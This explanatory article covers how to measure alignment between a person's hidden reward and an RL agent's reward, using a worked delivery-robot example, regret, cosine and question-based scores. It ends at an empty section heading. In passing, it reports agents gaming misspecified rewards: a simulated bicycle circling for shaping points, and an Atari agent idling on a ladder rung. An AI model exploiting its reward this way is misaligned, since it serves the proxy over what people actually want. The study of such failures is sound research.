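# Measuring Reward Alignment Between Humans and Autonomous Agents When the Human's True Reward Cannot Be Observed

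## What is compared, and why the human's reward is hidden

Reward alignment is the degree to which an autonomous agent's reward function agrees with what a person wants from it. In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, an agent such as a robot or a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Designers choose the reward to represent the task, and if they choose badly, the agent gets better at something they didn't want. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) defines reward alignment as the extent to which a reward function preserves human preferences.

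McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of the broader term "value alignment" vary widely, are often shallow and are sometimes missing. Some researchers mean that the objective functions of person and machine should agree. Others mean that a machine should follow norms that serve a society's values. The first meaning is narrower but better suited to measurement, although measuring it requires access to both objective functions and researchers usually have access to one at most.

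### States, features and returns

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in some state (for a delivery robot: where it is, what it carries, who is nearby) and takes an action (turn, wait, speed up), which leads to the next state. The reward function assigns a number to that step. A trajectory is one complete sequence of states and actions, such as a single drive from the depot to a customer's door, and its return is the total reward along the way:

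G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. When chance plays a part, the best policy is the one with the highest average return.

Much of the work on measuring alignment assumes a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of features. A feature is some measurable aspect of behaviour, and its weight is how much one unit of it adds to or subtracts from the reward. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, write this as R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) contains the features of state s and w contains their weights. They point out that the assumption restricts little, because a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. This is mathematically true, but it helps less when the weights have to come from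 questioning a person, because people cannot put a sensible weight on a quantity they cannot interpret.

### A delivery robot with three routes

Suppose a person and a delivery robot each have a reward that depends on the minutes a delivery takes, the number of near passes to people, and the number of spills. The person's weights are -1, -4 and -10, so one near pass is as bad as four extra minutes and one spill is as bad as ten. The robot's weights are -1, -1 and -10. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and the robot can take three routes.

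| Route | Minutes | Near passes | Spills | Return, person's weights | Return, agent's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 0 | -18 | -9 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 0 | -10 | -10 |
| C | 5 | 1 | 1 | -19 | -16 |

Route A gives the person a return of 6 × (-1) + 3 × (-4) = -18 and the agent a return of 6 × (-1) + 3 × (-1) = -9. The agent takes route A, although the person wants route B.

Regret measures the disagreement as the return lost, under one reward function, by following a policy other than the best one for that function. Under the person's weights, the best route returns -10 and the robot's route returns -18, so the regret is -10 - (-18) = 8. Because a minute has weight -1, this loss is as bad for the person as eight more minutes of waiting. Yet the two reward functions share the same features, two of their three weights, and the same worst route.

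### Rewards that differ and change nothing

Two reward functions can differ in every number and still lead to the same behaviour, most simply when they differ only in scale. If the person's weights were doubled to -2, -8 and -20, every return would double and the regret would be 16, but B would still be the best route. The size of a regret therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is fixed.

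Shaping, the less obvious case, means adding small rewards along the way. Designers often do this because agents learn slowly when the only reward comes at the end of a task, but the added rewards can backfire. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and gains 100 at the goal. If it also gets 3 points for each move in the right direction, moving forward and then back earns (3 - 1) - 1 = 1 point, so repeating this forever earns more points than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without penalising it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

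The remedy comes from the paper that the slides present, Ng, Harada and Russell's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to each step's reward only the change in potential:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) - Φ(s)

Here a is the action and s′ the state it leads to. This is potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Over a whole trajectory, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, so only -Φ of the starting state remains, and that is the same whatever the agent does.

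The delivery robot example illustrates the cancellation if we set the potential to minus the number of blocks left to the customer's door and start the robot seven blocks away. Each block nearer adds 1 point and each block further away subtracts 1, so every route that reaches the door gains exactly 7 points, even if it includes detours. The agent's returns become -2, -3 and -9, in the same order as before.

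The guarantee requires the final state to have a potential of zero when there is no discounting, as the customer's door does here. For tasks that never end, Muslimani and colleagues proved that shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking of two behaviours if and only if both begin from the same mix of starting states. The potential must also stay fixed while the agent learns, and Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many current systems revise their guidance during training. Ng, Harada and Russell showed that any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or rescaling may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the environment.

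Comparing rewards step by step would show a large difference between the shaped and unshaped robots, even though they drive identically. Some distances between reward functions, such as the one in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), therefore remove shaping first.

### Why nobody can look up the person's reward

The robot example starts from the person's weights, but nobody can look up a real person's weights, not even that person. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the difficulty of designing rewards partly to the user's having only an implicit understanding of the objective. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) says that people, including experts, often find it difficult or impossible to list their objectives completely, accurately and in a form that an agent can plan with.

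The best evidence on completeness comes from research on decision making. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school and to write down every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of 28 and marked which of these they had already written down. The 62 students who correctly completed the task ticked 13.6 objectives on average. They had thought of 6.0 of these unaided and recognised the other 7.6 only when they saw the list.

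A printed list encourages people to tick items, so the count alone may exaggerate how much they forget. The students' rankings are stronger evidence. Although they had recently made this very decision, 71% had failed to write down at least one of the objectives they ranked in their own top five, and 10% had missed the one they ranked first. A follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), summarises the research by saying that people often miss up to half of the objectives they later call important. A person who describes the ideal delivery without mentioning near passes may still care about them a good deal.

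People who are given the complete list of features can still choose poor weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, all with advanced degrees, the eight features of Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must touch down between two flags. The practitioners set the eight weights to match an expert's preferences, which they could study through the expert's choices between pairs of video clips. Five of them worked without a score showing how well their weights reproduced those choices. After an average of 50 adjustments each, their reward functions trained landers that reached the pad in 20% of test runs. The reported standard error is also 0.20. If it describes the spread across those five people, one person's weights must have worked nearly every time and the other four's almost never.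 The six who saw a running score reached 63%. The 20% rate is poor for specialists who had the right features, though the groups were tiny and the practitioners were matching someone else's preferences instead of stating their own.

The same behaviour fits many reward functions, so watching what people do instead of asking them does not identify their reward. Suppose the person picks route B and an observer already knows that a minute has weight -1. The choice shows that, for this person, a near pass is worse than 4/3 of a minute, since otherwise A would win, and that a near pass and a spill together are worse than five minutes, since otherwise C would win. Weights of -1, -2 and -4 meet both conditions, and so do weights of -1, -100 and -10. The first set ranks C above A, which reverses the person's real order. Brown and colleagues note that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same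 best policy, and that every policy is a best one when the reward is zero everywhere.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) questions whether a person has a single "true reward function" at all. Recovering one would require either feedback that is consistent with it or a learning method that corrects perfectly for feedback that is biased and changes over time. The paper finds no convincing proposal for such a method at scale. Even if no such function exists, an agent can still match or fail to match a person's choice of B over A this morning. Predicting next year's choices from that one, however, relies heavily on the assumption of a fixed reward.

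Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher writes the true reward and a program answers as a person with that reward would. Method papers still rely on such tests. For example, *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) scores its learned rewards against a known one. Some measures only work in simulation. Of the three in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), two require the true weights, and only the third, how well the learned model predicts a user's answers to new questions, also works with real people. But people need reward learning precisely when nobody can write down the true reward, as *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) observes.

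Human approval usually stands in for the true reward. Developers train a policy on the learned reward and ask people whether they like the results. According to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), this check is weak because it uses the same signal as the training, so the two tend to fail together. If people who judge short clips of deliveries tend to overlook near passes, a reward learned from their judgements will give near passes too little weight, and the same people will approve the finished robot.

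### Wanting a route and predicting one

Researchers use the same tools to study whether the agent's reward matches what the person wants and whether the person correctly understands the agent's reward. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, began with the second question. In their setting, a robot infers a person's reward through interaction, and a person who can see where the robot has gone wrong can teach it better. They proposed to test people's understanding by asking them about the robot's features and weights, having them choose between trajectories, and having them demonstrate what they think the robot's best behaviour is. The robot's own reward provides the ground truth for this question. Sanneman later proposed measures for the first question as well, including for cases where the person's reward cannot be observed.

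An assessor who words a question loosely can confuse the robot's alignment with the person's understanding of the robot. "Which route do you want?" and "Which route will the robot take?" have different right answers. Suppose the person wrongly believes that the robot shares their weights and demonstrates B as its best route. By the robot's reward, B scores only 1 lower than A, the route the robot actually takes (-10 against -9), but by the person's reward, A scores 8 lower than B. Someone else might predict A correctly and understand the robot perfectly, but the robot would be just as badly aligned.

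For either question, agreement can mean similar rewards or similar behaviour. Sanneman distinguishes feature alignment, which is how similar the person's and agent's features and weights are, from policy alignment, which is how similar the resulting policies are. The robot does fairly well on feature alignment but fails on policy alignment.

What an assessor can measure depends on what the human and the agent each reveal about their values. Brown and colleagues call values explicit when their holder can write down the reward function, and implicit when they can only be inferred from the holder's actions or answers to questions about preferences. An agent's values may be either, but a real person's are nearly always implicit, so the first row of the table applies only to simulations.

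| From the person | With the agent's reward function in hand | With only the agent's behaviour in hand |
|---|---|---|
| The full reward function | Distance between the two rewards; regret of the agent's best policy | Regret of the behaviour observed |
| Answers about features and weights | Overlap in features and in the order of their weights | No direct measure; the assessor must first infer a reward from the behaviour |
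| Choices between pairs of trajectories | Share of choices that the agent's returns reproduce | Share of pairs in which the person chooses the agent's trajectory over an alternative |
| A ranking of several trajectories | Score for how closely the agent's returns reproduce the ranking | Place of the agent's own trajectory in the ranking |
| A demonstration of the best behaviour | Return that the demonstration loses by the agent's reward | Similarity of the two behaviours, with no price on the differences |

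## Comparing weights or comparing outcomes

An assessor who knows both reward functions can compare either their weights or the behaviour they lead to. The choice matters for the delivery robot, because its weights look very similar to the person's but its route gives the person a regret of 8. *Do we use the Right Measure?* (Wilde and Alonso-Mora, 2023) reviews the measures used in human-robot interaction when a robot has to learn a person's weights. Most are either parameter-based measures, which compare the weights, or reward-based measures, which compare the rewards from the resulting behaviour. A smaller group, called predictive measures, tests how well the learned reward predicts the person's choices.

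### The formulas

Let w be the person's weights, w′ the agent's weights, and φ(T) the feature totals along a trajectory T, so w·φ(T) is the return of T under the person's weights. T* is the best trajectory under the person's weights, and T′ is the best under the agent's.

| Measure | Formula | Delivery robot | Needs the person's true weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | w·w′ / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖) | 0.96 | Yes |
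| Mean squared error | average of (wᵢ - w′ᵢ)² over the features | 3 | Yes |
| Absolute regret | w·φ(T*) - w·φ(T′) | 8 | Yes |
| Relative reward | w·φ(T′) / w·φ(T*), inverted if returns are negative | 0.56 | Yes |
| Relative regret | 1 - relative reward | 0.44 | Yes |
| Prediction accuracy | share of the person's choices forecast correctly | 2 of 3 | No |
| Log-likelihood | log of the probability that the learned reward gives to the person's answers | -1.32 | No |

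The cosine, which many robotics papers call "alignment", measures the angle between the two lists of weights, treated as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and -1 when they are opposite. For the robot it is (1 + 4 + 100) / (√117 × √102) = 0.96, an angle of 16 degrees. The arrows' lengths don't affect the cosine, which is desirable because doubling every weight leaves behaviour unchanged. They do affect the mean squared error, so doubling the robot's weights would raise it from 3 to 35, although the robot would still take route A. If both lists are first rescaled to length 1, the mean squared error for n features is (2 - 2 × cosine)/n, so it gives no information beyond the cosine.

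Relative reward has a different weakness in that it depends on where zero lies. The person's returns for routes B and A are -10 and -18, so the relative reward is 10/18 = 0.56. If the person also counted 100 points for every completed delivery, the returns would be 90 and 82 and the relative reward would be 0.91, although the robot would drive as before and the regret would still be 8. When returns can be both positive and negative, the ratio is meaningless unless the returns are first normalised.

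Predictive measures require only the person's answers to some test questions, though a log-likelihood also requires a model of how returns turn into choices. A common model sets the probability of choosing one trajectory over another at 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the first trajectory's return minus the second's. Under this model, the robot's weights give the person's choice of B over A a probability of only 27%. Their log-likelihood over the three pairs of routes is -1.32, while the person's own weights would have one of -0.31. If the learner is unsure of the weights, it averages the probability of the answers over the plausible weights before taking the log.

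*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* points out that a log-likelihood has no direct interpretation and is more useful for comparing methods. It also penalises bad forecasts only lightly when people's answers are noisy. In the paper's two user studies, with 18 and 14 participants, people taught a robot to serve a drink. Slider answers led to significantly better forecasts than answers of "this one", "that one" or "about equal". Yet participants did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, so better forecasts may make little difference to the behaviour a person gets.

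### Why similar weights can lead to a bad route

The best route changes in jumps as the weights change. Suppose we keep the robot's weights for minutes and spills at -1 and -10 and set its weight for near passes to -x. The robot takes A when x is below 4/3 and B when x is above 4/3, which is also the person's break-even point.

| Robot's near-pass weight | Cosine with the person's weights | Route taken | Regret |
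|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.929 | A | 8 |
| -1 | 0.961 | A | 8 |
| -1.3 | 0.969 | A | 8 |
| -1.4 | 0.971 | B | 0 |
| -4 | 1 | B | 0 |
| -100 | 0.461 | B | 0 |

Changing the robot's weight from 0 to -1.3 does not reduce the person's regret, but changing it to -1.4 eliminates the regret. A robot with a weight of -100 has very poor cosine similarity to the person's weights, yet it still chooses the best of these routes.

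Wilde and Alonso-Mora explain that this is typical of planning problems. If the robot chooses from a finite set of trajectories, the return it earns for the person is constant over whole regions of weights and changes only at their borders. Something similar happens when the robot can move freely. It may take the same tight detour around an obstacle over a range of weights, then switch to the other side once the weight on path length is high enough.

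Learned rewards can also have poor weights and still produce good behaviour. In a driving simulation with ten features, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* reports a relative reward of 1 after 20 slider questions, although the cosine was only 0.86 or 0.76, depending on how the robot chose its questions. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) proposes learning a reward only until all the remaining candidates rank trajectories the same way, because further questions might refine the weights but would not change the ranking.

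The cosine also depends on features irrelevant to the decision. Neither A nor B involves a spill, so the spill weight does not affect the choice between them, but it contributes 100 of the 105 points in the numerator. Without it, the cosine would be 0.86. The cosine also changes with the units. If we measured time in hours, the time weight would be -60 for both the person and the robot and the cosine would rise to 0.999, although the routes, the returns and the regret of 8 would stay the same. A cosine is hard to interpret unless the features have comparable ranges.

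### Two estimates that swap places

Wilde and Alonso-Mora illustrate the weaknesses of both kinds of measure with a robot that drives at constant speed along Dubins paths, paths for a vehicle that moves only forwards and cannot turn too sharply. The robot can choose its turning radius within limits. The person cares about path length and jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration, which make a ride uncomfortable) and gives each a weight of 0.5. One estimate of these weights puts 0.4 on length and 0.6 on jerk, and a second does the reverse. Compared with the true weights, both estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and a mean squared error of 0.01.

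| Weights the robot uses (length, jerk) | Return to the person, first task | Regret | Return to the person, second task | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (the person's own) | -5.84 | 0 | -3.39 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | -5.92 | 0.08 | -3.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | -6.36 | 0.52 | -3.39 | 0 |

The estimate that stresses jerk is clearly better in the first task, but the estimate that stresses length earns the best possible return in the second, which differs only in where the robot has to go. Someone who tested only on the first task would choose the wrong estimate for the second. The published table lists the relative reward of the length-stressing estimate in the second task as .1, which must be a misprint for 1, since its return equals the best one and its regret is 0.

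Two theorems in the paper describe the worst cases. According to the first, the regret can be arbitrarily large unless the cosine is exactly 1. Suppose the delivery robot must choose between 2,000 extra minutes and 1,000 near passes. It chooses the near passes, which carry a penalty of 1,000 under its own weights but 4,000 under the person's, 2,000 more than the person's penalty for the extra minutes. Scaling up both options would make this regret as large as we like, while the cosine stayed at 0.96. If the weights were more similar, we could still make the regret as large by choosing the trade-off more carefully.

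This proof idea requires features without an upper limit, which real tasks rarely have. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) proves a bound for features between 0 and 1 and positive weights that sum to 1. If the absolute errors in the weights add up to ε, the regret is at most 2ε. For the delivery robot, we can divide each feature by its largest value among the three routes and subtract the result from 1, so a route scores higher the further it is below the maximum. The person's weights become 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, and the robot's become 0.43, 0.13 and 0.43. The errors add up to 0.49, so the bound is 0.98, on a scale where no loss can exceed 1. The actual regret is 0.25. The bound is useful when the weights are nearly right, but with errors this large it rules out almost no possible regret.

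The second theorem shows that an agent's relative reward can be close to 1 in a training task and still fall to 0 in some test tasks. For instance, if roadworks closed route A, the delivery robot would take route B and score a perfect relative reward of 1. The assessor would discover the problem only when the road reopened.

### How often the measures disagree

Worst cases may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also simulated three robot tasks: a Dubins car (three features), a driving simulator (four) and a robot arm serving drinks (eight). For each task they drew 100 random lists of weights, picked some as the person's and treated all 100 as estimates that a learning method might have produced. They repeated this 40 times, which gave 1,000 combinations of a person and a task instance, such as a particular start and goal. For each combination they calculated the Pearson correlation, which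 is 1 when two measures rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Task | Cosine and relative reward: mean correlation (range) | Relative reward in training and in testing: mean correlation (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Dubins car | .41 (-.30 to .96) | .44 (-.50 to .97) |
| Driving | .45 (-.39 to .96) | .48 (-.57 to .90) |
| Serving drinks | .45 (-.06 to .87) | .80 (-.21 to 1.00) |

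The ranges are more worrying than the means. For some people and instances the cosine predicted the reward almost perfectly, and for others a higher cosine went with a lower reward. In some driving instances nearly any estimate with a cosine above 0.5 did well, so the cosine understated the robot's performance. In some Dubins instances, estimates with a cosine of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the relative reward, which was normalised within each plot. An assessor with a real robot would not know which case applied.

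The estimates were random, however. A working learning method would produce estimates closer to the truth, so the correlations may not hold for the errors that assessors usually meet. *Improving through Interaction* (Dennler, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used learned weights and reports both cosine and regret, as complementary measures. With eight features and 100 simulated users, two of its methods had almost identical average cosines (.847 and .849) but average regrets of .413 and .332. This fits the earlier result, but each regret has a standard error of .04, so the difference could be chance.

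Training reward predicted test reward much better in the drink-serving task than in the two driving tasks. Even in the drink-serving task, the correlation was sometimes negative, so one test instance is not enough. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest using several, perhaps chosen to expose errors.

Outcomes measured in simulation raise a further problem, because the simulator may be wrong. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) collects published checks of methods for evaluating robot policies against real results. In one check, simulated and real scores had a correlation of .971 across four policies, but the worst-case regret on a single task could still be about .30, where 1 is the maximum. With so few policies, simulated scores can follow real ones closely overall and still be highest for the wrong policy.

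### A small reward for a means to an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a reward function with weights similar to the human's can still produce the worst possible behaviour. People want some things for their own sake and others only because of what they lead to. This can happen when the reward function gives a small reward to something of the second kind.

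Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the means state, which has a reward of -1. From there it can stay or move to the end state, which has a large reward M, and then it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

When M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the end. It earns -1 + 100 = 99 points in 102 steps, or 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do. Now suppose the agent's reward function is correct except that it gives +1 for the means instead of -1.

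| Behaviour | Average by the true reward | Average by the faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always move on | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | -1 | 1 |

Under the faulty reward, staying at the means earns 1 per step, more than the 101/102 ≈ 0.99 the agent would otherwise average. The agent therefore goes there and never leaves, and the person gets -1 per step, the lowest average any policy can produce. Yet if we treat the rewards of the three states as weights, the cosine between (0, -1, 100) and (0, 1, 100) is 0.9998. The agent's behavior again changes abruptly at a threshold. It stays at the means only if its reward there exceeds εM/(1 + ε), about 0.99, so a faulty reward of 0.98 would have done no harm.

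Marklund and colleagues define the error more generally as a mixture of reward and value, where the value of a state reflects the rewards the agent can expect after reaching it. The means has a low reward but a high value. The faulty reward above is equivalent to a mixture of about 98% true reward and 2% value. They prove that for any fixed share of value, however small, the agent ends up with -1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. For example, with a share of at least 10%, the proof holds when M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30.

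Such mixtures can easily arise when an agent learns from people's choices. Someone comparing two short clips is likely to prefer the one that leads somewhere good, but common learning methods assume that the choice reflects only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues cite an agent that learned the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. It had to use a ladder to get a key and finish the level, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely because its learned reward function rewarded it for being there. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem when rewards are undiscounted, because an agent gains no shaping reward by staying still.

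The theorem covers only the three-state example, and the authors leave a general version to future work. They expect problems where the agent can seldom revisit high-reward states but can easily stay in, or return to, a state that leads to them. If the agent can revisit the high-reward states often, the same error is harmless. For example, if ε were 1, the agent could reach the end every third step and would earn 101/3 = 33.7 per step under the faulty reward, so it would have no reason to stop at the means. The cosine would be 0.9998 in both environments because its formula doesn't include the environment.

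### What weights are still good for

This independence from the environment is also the main advantage of comparing weights. A regret of 8 describes one choice among three routes, whereas matching weights would give the right behaviour in every neighbourhood where the same features matter. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) proves that two lists of weights with cosine c rank a share 1 - arccos(c)/π of pairs of alternatives in the same order, if the differences between the alternatives are equally likely to point in any direction. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to about 91% of pairs and 0.98 to about 94%. The delivery robot ranks only two of its three pairs correctly, and the pair it gets wrong decides the route.

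The cosine should therefore be a better guide to average performance over many varied decisions, and simulations by Flanigan and Si support this. A program learned the weights of simulated people who had to choose between two options even when they were torn or indifferent. In those cases, some flipped a coin, some followed their most important feature and some favoured the option most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14% to 24% of the maximum possible error. Over random decisions with five options each, the average regret was only 0.5% to 2.6% of the typical gap between the best and worst option, and the cosine tracked it closely. But in the worst single decision, the regret was 17% to 39% of the largest possible gap. The average may matter most for a recommender system that makes thousands of small choices, but for a robot near people I expect most assessors to care more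 about the worst case.

Comparing weights also takes little computation. Computing regret requires finding the best behaviour under each reward function, which can be slow or impossible. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* avoids judging its learned rewards by the policies they produce because, in its environments, training any policy takes substantial resources and deriving an optimal one is intractable.

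Finally, comparing weights shows a designer what to repair. From a regret of 8, the designer can tell that the robot took a bad route but not why, and might wrongly raise the penalty for spills. With the weight of a minute fixed at -1 for both, the two lists differ only in the near-pass weight, which is -1 for the robot and -4 for the person. Any value below -4/3 would correct the robot's choice among these three routes, and -4 would correct it everywhere. The cosine loses this information because it reduces the lists to one number, so an assessor should keep the individual weights alongside it. With a real person, the assessor has to get those weights by asking questions.

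## Four measures built from questions to people

An assessor who cannot observe a person's reward weights can ask the person questions and compare the answers with the agent's reward. Sanneman and Shah propose four ways to ask. People can describe what matters in their own words (free response), pick features from a list (feature sub-selection), choose between trajectories (preference elicitation) or show the trajectory they consider best (best demonstration).

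Their 2021 paper defines all four as tests of how well a person understands the agent's reward, whereas Sanneman later proposed four metrics for alignment itself. The 2021 formulas can also measure alignment when the person's reward is hidden, because they don't use it. Each compares the person's answers with something the assessor can compute from the agent's reward. The assessor only has to change the question from "What does the robot care about?" to "What do you care about?" A mismatch then counts as misalignment rather than the person's error.

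### What people answer and how the answers become scores

In free response, Sanneman and Shah ask participants how they think the robot makes decisions, which factors it uses and how important each factor is relative to the others. To test alignment, an assessor would ask what makes one delivery better than another. A coder then turns the answer into a set of features, F_H, and a set of pairwise orderings, W_H, such as "a spill matters more than a minute". The agent's reward provides the matching sets F_A and W_A. The score is the number of items the two sides share, divided by the number of different items that either side has:

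FR = |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∩ (F_A ∪ W_A)| / |(F_H ∪ W_H) ∪ (F_A ∪ W_A)|

The coder has a good deal of discretion. "Keep out of people's way" could refer to near passes, blocked pavements or both. "Above all, don't spill anything" ranks spills above every other feature without naming the others. If two coders work separately, the assessor can at least see how much the score depends on such decisions.

Feature sub-selection (FS) uses the same formula, but participants tick the relevant features on a list and give each a relative weight. The score uses only the order of these weights, although the assessor should keep the numbers. No coder has to interpret the answers, but someone has to write the list. Sanneman and Shah's lists include features that the robot does not use. Ticking one is an error in a test of understanding, but it may be the most useful answer in a test of alignment. If a customer ticks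 "noise at night" and the robot's reward has no such feature, the assessor has found a gap. The assessor would miss that gap if the list held only the agent's own features and some obvious filler, so they should first collect candidate features from other customers.

Preference elicitation (PE) presents several trajectories and asks which is best. The score is the share of questions on which the person's choice, q_H, matches the choice implied by the agent's returns, q_A:

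PE = |q_H ∩ q_A| / |q_A|

For the best demonstration (BD), the person shows the trajectory they consider best, T_H. If R′ is the return under the agent's reward and T′ is the agent's best trajectory, the published score is one minus the normalised regret:

BD = 1 - (R′(T′) - R′(T_H)) / R′(T′)

Sanneman and Shah add the scores to get a feature composite F = FR + FS, a policy composite P = PE + BD and an overall composite C = F + P. They weight the four measures equally because each should lie between 0 and 1, so the maximum of C is 4. The scheme covers only linear rewards.

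### Which trajectories to compare

The assessor also has to decide which trajectories to show. Sanneman and Shah use a strategy from Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, who wanted robots to learn a person's weights from as few choices as possible. The robot keeps a probability for every list of weights it considers plausible and asks the question with the largest information gain:

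information gain = H(answer) - average over the plausible weights of H(answer, given the weights)

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the person would hesitate even if their weights were known, so subtracting it favours questions that people find easy. An older method, volume removal, ignores how hard a question is to answer. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under volume removal. They also describe a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the possible speeds in half, but nobody can tell the two options apart.

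For the delivery robot, suppose the assessor knows the person's weights for minutes and spills and thinks the near-pass weight is equally likely to be -1 or -4. With the choice model from the previous section, asking about A and B yields 0.53 bits of information, and asking about A and C yields 0.15 bits. Asking about B and C yields only 0.001 bits, because B is clearly better than C under either weight.

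Choosing questions this way changes the score. An assessor who asks about all three pairs finds that the person and the robot agree on two of them, but one who asks only the most informative question, A against B, finds no agreement because that is the pair on which they differ. Informative questions are good for learning weights, but they over-represent choices on which plausible rewards disagree. To estimate how often the person and the agent agree in ordinary deliveries, the assessor needs a random sample of pairs. To compare two agents, the assessor needs to use the same pairs for both.

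The number of questions to ask also depends on whether the answers are used for learning or scoring. For learning, Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, such as for the person's time, and prove that the robot should stop when no remaining question is worth its penalty. For scoring, sampling error matters more. If the true rate of agreement is two thirds, the standard error is about 0.09 with 30 random pairs and 0.05 with 100.

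An assessor can use a demonstration to choose later questions. Route B contains no spills, so a person who demonstrates it reveals little about how bad a spill is. The assessor could next ask about routes that differ in spills. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) proposes a similar method for robots that learn rewards. During later choices, the robot directs the person's attention to features that their earlier input left underspecified. The method assumes a set of candidate features, so it cannot discover one that nobody has listed.

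### The delivery robot's scores

Suppose the person from the running example answers every question fully and accurately. They name minutes, near passes and spills, and rank a spill above a near pass and a near pass above a minute.

| Measure | Where the person and the agent agree | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FR and FS (each) | 3 features and 2 orderings, out of 7 different items | 0.71 |
| PE | 2 of 3 pairs | 0.67 |
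| BD, published formula | Person shows B: -10 against the agent's best of -9 | 1.11 |
| BD, divided by the range | Loss of 1 out of a possible 7 | 0.86 |

The seven items are the three features, the two orderings that put spills first, the person's "a near pass is worse than a minute" and the agent's "a near pass is as bad as a minute". If the coder recorded no ties, six items would remain and the score would be 5/6, or 0.83. A study should decide whether to record ties before anyone answers.

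The published demonstration formula gives a score above its supposed maximum. The loss is -9 - (-10) = 1, but dividing it by the best return, -9, gives a negative number, so the formula adds 1/9 when it should subtract 1/9. Worse demonstrations therefore score higher, and if the person demonstrated C, the agent's worst route, the score would be 1.78.

The formula simplifies to R′(T_H)/R′(T′), which is the relative reward from the previous section with the person and the agent swapped. It therefore has the same problem of depending on where zero is set, and the score is undefined if the agent's best return is 0.

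Dividing the loss by the range from the agent's best route to its worst solves this:

BD = 1 - (R′(T′) - R′(T_H)) / (R′(T′) - R′(T_worst))

For the robot this is 1 - 1/7 = 0.86, and the score stays the same if we add a constant to every return or rescale them all. But the score now depends on which routes the assessor includes. If the set also contained a route with a return of -109, B would score 0.99. A robot that can drive anywhere may have no worst route, since it could circle the block forever. The assessor then has to impose a time limit or use another reference point, such as the average return of random driving.

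### Nearly aligned by one reward, badly misaligned by the other

The robot is about to take a route that the person dislikes almost as much as the worst one, despite a high demonstration score of 0.86. Under the person's weights, taking A instead of B loses 8 of a possible 9 points, so the same formula would give the robot 0.11.

The robot's reward is nearly the same for A and B, but the difference matters a great deal to the person. The demonstration measure can use only the robot's reward. Changing the robot's near-pass weight from -1 to -1.3 would raise the score to 0.98 without changing the robot's route or the person's loss.

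A high demonstration score therefore shows that the agent would lose little by doing what the person wants, but it is poor evidence of how much the person loses from what the agent does. The simplest way to investigate the person's loss is to show them the robot's route next to the one they demonstrated. If they still prefer B, the assessor can ask how many extra minutes they would accept to avoid the three near passes on route A. Someone with the weights above would accept up to 12. Since A is only four minutes faster, the net loss is eight minutes, which equals the hidden regret. Real answers would be much rougher, but they would still distinguish a loss of 8 from a loss of 1. None of the four measures includes such a question.

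### Answers that mislead

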